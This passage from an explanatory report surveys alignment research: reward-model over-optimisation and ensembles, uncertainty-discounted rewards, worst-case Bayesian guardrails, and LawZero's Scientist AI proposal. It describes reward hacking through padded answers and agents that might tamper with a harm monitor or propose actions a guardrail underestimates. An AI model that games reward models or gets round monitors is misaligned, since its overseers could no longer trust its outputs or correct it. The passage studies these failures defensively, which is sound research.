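ACCEL with the oracle generalised correctly on all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. In the corner task, every combination of adversary and estimator worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training failed. PLR with the simpler estimator was the weakest combination overall. Below some share, each method learned the proxy goal if it couldn't get enough distinguishing levels into its collection.

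ACCEL with the simpler estimator performed badly on keys and chests, worse than standard training. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent rarely opens many by chance. The highest recorded return in those levels therefore stayed low, which made the policy's regret look small, and ACCEL filled its collection with other levels. Its ability to multiply levels may have made the mistake worse.

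In the dish task, training for longer did not make up for the lack of an adversary. At low shares, standard training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. Those methods took about twice as long per run because the agent also has to play levels that are only candidates for training.

The researchers also replaced regret with low return, so the adversary looked for levels where the agent scored badly. For most training mixtures in the corner task, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. The resulting agents performed poorly even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

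When no training level places the cheese outside the corner, an adversary that can only replay or slightly alter those levels has no counterexamples to amplify. Even then, a version of ACCEL whose edits could also move the cheese avoided goal misgeneralisation. Its designers had to allow the cheese to move, but they did not have to know that the mouse would learn to go to the corner. Training also has to reward the agent correctly in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and acknowledge that a written reward may be wrong in these rare cases.

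### Treating the written reward as evidence

If the designer of CoinRun had seen coins only at the end of levels and had written a reward for reaching the end, minimax regret would train the agent to reach the end more reliably, because regret is calculated from the written reward. This would be a case of reward misspecification, which Langosco and colleagues distinguish from goal misgeneralisation.

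Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward $\tilde R$ as evidence about the intended reward $R^*$. The evidence has to be read in light of the situations $E$ that the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R^* \mid \tilde R, E) \propto P(\tilde R \mid R^*, E)\,P(R^*).$$

Suppose the prior probability is 0.7 that the designer wants the agent to get the coin and 0.3 that she wants it to reach the end of the level. If every coin she has seen was at the end, she might write "reward for reaching the end" with probability 0.5 if she wants the coin and, say, 0.9 if she wants the end. If she writes it, the posterior probability that she wants the coin is $0.35/(0.35+0.27) \approx 0.56$, so both goals remain plausible. If she had also seen coins in the middle of levels, she would be much less likely to write that reward while wanting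 the coin. If that probability is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the posterior for the coin falls to about 0.11.

The written reward is therefore strong evidence only about the kinds of situation the designer considered. The calculation needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the intended one, and a realistic model of how people write rewards. Like the Bayesian calculation for cows and camels, it keeps the alternatives open.

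Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues from economic theory that training a language model on one fixed weighting of preferences has a drawback when the objectives are uncertain, because the model becomes less adaptable to other objectives. He generally favours training predictors without such preferences and having users apply their own afterwards, but he shows that building preferences in can be better when applying them well is too demanding for users.

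### When length stands in for quality

For language models, nobody writes the reward by hand. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to score answers accordingly. A common choice of loss assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_2$ to $y_1$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the language model, here called the policy, to produce answers with high scores, or use the scores to pick one of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$).

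Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs because longer answers are often more complete. A reward model that always scores the longer answer 0.62 points higher, regardless of content, predicts this rate exactly and matches people's choices 65% of the time. A model that measures completeness imperfectly could be just as accurate. The two models differ once the policy starts to pad its answers, because padding adds length but nothing useful.

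Training against the reward model makes such answers more common. The reward model's score keeps rising, while the quality people care about rises at first and then often falls. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Developers usually limit it with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point, which also limits how much the policy can improve.

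### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, disagreement among their scores can indicate that an answer exploits one of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained network on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

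An invented example shows what each rule can detect. The last column gives the result of subtracting half the variance. The table also includes the median, which other researchers have used.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Exploits one model's error | 5.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
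| Padded, and all five reward length | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The mean prefers the second answer to the sound one, and the other three rules do not. All four rank the padded answer first.

Coste and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a larger, 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. This model labelled the training pairs and later scored the policy's answers. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

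With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy (70% in the abstract). Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented over-optimisation with both clean and noisy labels, but averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

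In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these rules prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With noisy labels, variance across the ensemble grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy maximised the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when the score included the variance penalty.

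These are good results for errors that vary between models, which are the kind this test is suited to. Its label flips are random, so they have no consistent direction. Real raters may share a preference for length, which would bias all five models the same way. The experiment also treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so if that model rewards padding, padding counts as an improvement.

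### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third was summarising news articles faithfully, with a reward model trained on judgements of whether one text follows from another. They also varied the ensemble members more thoroughly, by pretraining five networks from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuning each network five times. This gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

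The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on both human-preference tasks. Reward models are therefore underspecified in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. Training a policy against one reward model increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

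Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed with each other more, even about answers that models with other pretraining scored much lower. This suggests that ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues, whose members all start from one pretrained network, miss some errors. In the policy experiments, ensembles of five models with different pretraining generalised better than ensembles of five with different fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Combining the members' scores by taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation worked better than using the lowest score.

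Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and the assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the ensemble members made similar errors, as in the last row of the invented example, probably because they learned from the same preferences, in which length or format was correlated with quality. New seeds change what a network learns, but they don't add preference pairs in which a short answer is better than a padded one.

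This test is more realistic than the one with a gold model, although the judges were still models. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it might make the same errors. The researchers therefore added a second judge that was not trained on those data.

Ensembles that use less compute are unlikely to solve this problem. Scoring heads that share a network can weigh its features differently, but they all rely on the same learned features. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear heads on one shared network and found that they protected about as well as three separate reward models, again with a larger model as the judge. In its review of later designs, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which linear heads did worse than LoRA ensembles, whose members each add a small set of trainable weights to the shared network. It also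 notes that improved single reward models can still inherit systematic biases.

Several methods from earlier sections can leave a bias towards long answers uncorrected. HyRe helps only if some ensemble member already scores padding lower. Group-robust preference optimisation protects groups of users, but all the groups may share the bias. FlowRL still makes padded answers more likely if the reward model scores them higher.

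### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement between models with disagreement between people. The agent keeps several networks that each estimate an action's long-term value, and several annotators also rate the action. The larger the standard deviation of the estimates or of the ratings, the less the reward counts when the agent chooses actions and learns.

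The method rests on an explicit assumption. If $\hat R$ is the reward used in training and $R^*$ the true one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)\big| \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$, where $f$ increases with both kinds of uncertainty. Large errors should therefore occur only where the networks or the annotators disagree. The paper also proves that the discounted updates still converge to a unique solution, but this does not show that the solution is the intended behaviour.

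Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than the baselines. That figure comes from gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares. The other tests used two simulated walking robots. The three annotators were also simulated, the added noise was random, and no test included a language model. These tests show what discounting can do when errors come with disagreement. If three annotators all preferred longer answers to the same degree, $\sigma_h$ would be zero, and the method would discount a padded answer only if the value networks' estimates for it happened to differ.

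## How should a system act while several hypotheses remain open?

One way to act before anyone knows which hypothesis is right is to lower a reward when estimates disagree, as Singha's agent does. Other rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same posterior.

### Four rules for one decision

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's computers proposes to delete a folder. Under the harmless hypothesis, the folder holds spare copies, and deleting it saves £100 in storage. Under the alarming hypothesis, which has a posterior probability of 5%, it holds the only copy of some records, and losing them would cost £10,000. Asking the folder's owner would settle the question but cost £20 in staff time.

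| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | Decision | Net gain if the folder holds spare copies | Net gain if it holds the only copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier hypothesis | 0% | delete | £100 | −£9,900 |
| Average the hypotheses | 5% | keep | £0 | £0 |
| Guard against the worst plausible hypothesis | 100% | keep | £0 | £0 |
| Abstain and ask | – | ask first | £80 | −£20 |

A system that averages over the hypotheses keeps the folder because the expected loss from deleting it is £500 (5% of £10,000), which is more than the £100 saving. If the posterior of the alarming hypothesis were 0.5%, the expected loss would be £50 and the system would delete the folder. Under the worst-case rule, it would still keep the folder, provided that 0.5% counts as plausible.

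If the alarming hypothesis is false, asking costs £20 more than acting on the likelier one. A system that follows the worst-case rule gives up the £100 saving at both posteriors, while one that averages gives it up only when the alarming hypothesis has a probability of 5%. Asking has the highest expected gain at both posteriors, and deleting without asking is better only when that probability is below about 0.2%. But asking works only if someone knows the answer and the decision can wait.

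Averaging also allows some disasters. With a 0.5% chance of loss per folder, a system that deleted 1,000 such folders would save £100,000 and destroy about five sets of records. That is profitable at these prices, but the worst-case rule is more attractive for harms too serious to trade against storage costs.

### A bound on the true risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the worst-case rule a mathematical guarantee. If one of the hypotheses under consideration is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the correct hypothesis's estimate. An average can be lower, because the other hypotheses may outweigh the correct one. The difficulty is deciding which hypotheses to include, since some hypothesis will predict harm from almost any action.

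The system starts with a countable list of theories, each with a prior probability. Each theory predicts the observations and gives the chance of harm, $H=1$, from an action in context $x$. The list has to include the true theory with a prior above zero.

The simpler of their two results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution. After seeing data $D$, the system picks the theory $\tau$ with the largest product

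$$P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. A different theory can then have the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does, so the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

A developer can't tell from the result how much data is enough. In the folder example, the product is 0.05 for the alarming hypothesis and zero for the harmless one, so the system picks the alarming one. With a 6% chance of harm under the harmless hypothesis, its product would be 0.057, so the system would pick it and report a risk of 6%, even if the alarming hypothesis were true. A complete correlation also breaks the assumptions, because the animal and background rules then predict the same training labels.

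The stronger result lets observations depend on earlier ones, including the agent's own actions, and allows theories to make identical predictions. The system ranks the theories $i_1, i_2, \dots$ from highest to lowest posterior and keeps the set

$$I^{\alpha} = \Big\{ i_n : P(i_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D) \Big\}.$$

A theory stays if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $i^*$ be the true theory. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

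$$P(H=1 \mid x, i^*, D) \le \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(H=1 \mid x, i, D)$$

at every time and for every action.

In the proof, the inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average as data arrive. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, then implies that the true theory's posterior has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior. As long as it doesn't, the true theory stays in the set over which the maximum is taken.

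If the true theory has a prior of 0.05 and a developer accepts a 10% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. If the prior is instead one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below one in ten million, and the set could contain millions of theories. The developer doesn't know which theory is true, so choosing $\alpha$ requires assuming a minimum prior for the true theory.

### When the true theory is missing

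Bengio and colleagues use coin tosses to show why the list of hypotheses must include the true one. Suppose the only candidates are a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time, with equal priors, but the real coin is fair. A result of 45 heads and 55 tails is unremarkable for a fair coin, but it gives odds of $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of the 30% coin. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one candidate and near-certainty in the other.

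If heads meant harm and $\alpha$ were 0.001, the plausible set after those 100 tosses would contain only the 30% coin. The system would report a risk of 30% when the true risk was 50%.

The bound can still help when the true theory is among the candidates but the data don't distinguish it from a rival. Suppose one theory concerns whether harm happened and another concerns whether a monitor recorded harm. While the monitor works, the two predict the same observations, so their relative odds stay at their prior value. With a small enough $\alpha$, both stay in the set with high probability. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, a worst-case guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

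### A bandit that explodes

In the same paper's experiment, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by assigning each the same probability. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so pursuing high rewards conflicts with safety.

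Each guardrail blocks an action if its estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail that averages over the posterior prevented explosions when the limit was low but allowed many when it was higher. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the worst-case guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes a little better or worse.

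A 95% guarantee here requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005, which is in the very cautious range. With larger values, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk where protection mattered most, for actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on each action's risk was 10%. Twenty-five actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion, so a developer has to account for the number of future actions when setting the limit.

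The experiment is a fair test of how much is lost by acting cautiously, but it is easy in other respects because the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, which were few enough to score one by one.

### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate such risks for a much wider range of actions. Its world model generates causal explanations of the data and gives each a posterior probability, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those explanations. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm from an action that another AI proposed, and software would block the action if the estimate were too high.

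Scientist AI is meant not to be an agent. According to the proposal, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only outputs would be probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could still build an agent from it by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

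They prefer proportional sampling to reward maximisation because a maximiser can settle arbitrarily on one of several equally good explanations. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful. Training that maximises a score can assign all the probability to either one without lowering the score, so the estimated risk could be 0% or 100% depending on which one it happened to settle on. A system that samples explanations in proportion to their posterior probability would estimate 50%. They make the same argument about ambiguous instructions, where a maximiser might settle on an interpretation that contains a loophole.

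This argument supports any method that keeps a distribution, including the entropy-regularised ones the proposal mentions. The proposal leaves open how to treat unlikely dangers. An explanation with a posterior of 1% that predicts certain harm adds only one percentage point to the average probability of harm, whereas the 2024 bound would count that harm in full if the explanation were in the plausible set.

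In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses and estimate worst-case risks. In the long term, they propose training a new system from scratch on the Bayesian objective, to avoid tendencies that existing models pick up from imitating people or from reinforcement learning. They caution that researchers have so far tried the necessary inference methods only on short theories in particular domains.

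### What LawZero has published

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial funding at 40 million dollars, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts it at 30 million.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present LawZero's main new result, a mathematical safety argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. The design has two central requirements. The training data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor explains human claims instead of imitating them. Training must also never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a condition they call consequence invariance.

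The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even behind a guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

They divide all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If that largest share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

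The theorem follows by simple algebra, assuming such a limit exists. The safety case therefore depends on the sizes of the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot has 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

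A spurious cue can break independence. If 1% of predictors relied on a cue that made all 10,000 exchanges look safe, the dangerous share would be 1%. Consequence invariance doesn't rule this out during training. It removes any reward for causing harm, but simplicity bias can lead a network to a shortcut without such a reward.

The safety case also measures safety against the Bayesian posterior, not against the unknown truth. If the data make a real danger look unlikely, even a perfect predictor will report that it is unlikely. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that announced the paper, says the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim is about training the predictor. A guardrail built on the predictor could still block useful actions, as the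 bandit experiment showed.

Much of the system is still a plan. The 2026 paper states what converting the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions. If dangerous predictors turned up often at similar training losses, that would show $R_{\text{shell}}$ is not small, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small.

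In late 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Scientist AI. It listed experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activations at one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. The experiments may help researchers study whether models can tell that they are in training, but they don't test the Scientist AI design.

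### Support from the UK AI Security Institute

The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes Bayesian methods for Scientist AI in its research agenda. The stated reason is that an advanced agent with an incomplete or mistaken task has an incentive to exploit errors in human supervision. A Bayesian system could instead report its own beliefs about a statement, not just what a person would say about it.

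The agenda treats several basic parts of the design as open problems. Researchers still have to choose a language for the prior and keep each hypothesis consistent with itself and with the others. They also need benchmarks that compare a Scientist AI's honesty with that of existing systems.

LawZero is among the first recipients of the fund's grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and total funding of £27 million, but gives no figure for LawZero. The grant supports work on tracking where web data come from and how trustworthy they are, and on two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. These components would communicate in natural language so that people could inspect the reasoning. Expert reviewers found the plan worth funding, but the grant is not evidence that the method works.

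### Objections and replies

Most of the replies to the objections below come from the people who propose the system. One objection is that the true hypothesis may be missing. The reply in the 2026 safety case is that the system's theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. But a theory the system can express may still have a very small prior. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about $10^{-30}$. The 2024 bound would then need an even smaller $\alpha$, and the plausible set could become too large to search. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as a short account of how an action could go wrong, but they leave this to future work.

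The approximate posterior may also be overconfident. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that their training objective has a single correct solution, which the network should approach as computing power grows. Until then, a developer can add a safety margin. For example, if the estimate could be wrong by two percentage points, the guardrail would treat a risk of 4% as 6%. This requires a reliable limit on the error, which is hard to obtain when nobody can compute the true posterior. The agent could also learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, much as language models learn to exploit a reward model. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

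Too much caution can block useful actions, and more data may not fix this, because a simple theory that fits all the data may still wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm. The 2024 paper suggests that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions. The 2026 design addresses part of the problem by comparing the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, so it doesn't block an answer just because the situation is already dangerous. But the analysis assumes that withholding is the safe default. In an emergency, withholding the correct dose of a drug could do more harm than giving it, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. They also note that the risks of many answers could add up to an unacceptable level, even if the risk of each answer is acceptable.

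Cost may be the hardest objection for a small nonprofit to answer. Bengio told reporters at LawZero's launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World. He hopes to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the most advanced systems. The 2025 proposal would do most of the computation during training so that each answer requires less. It would also generate training examples with the world model, which could reduce the need for real data but not for computing power. Fine-tuning an existing model would cost less, but that model may already have learned the tendencies that training from scratch is meant to avoid.
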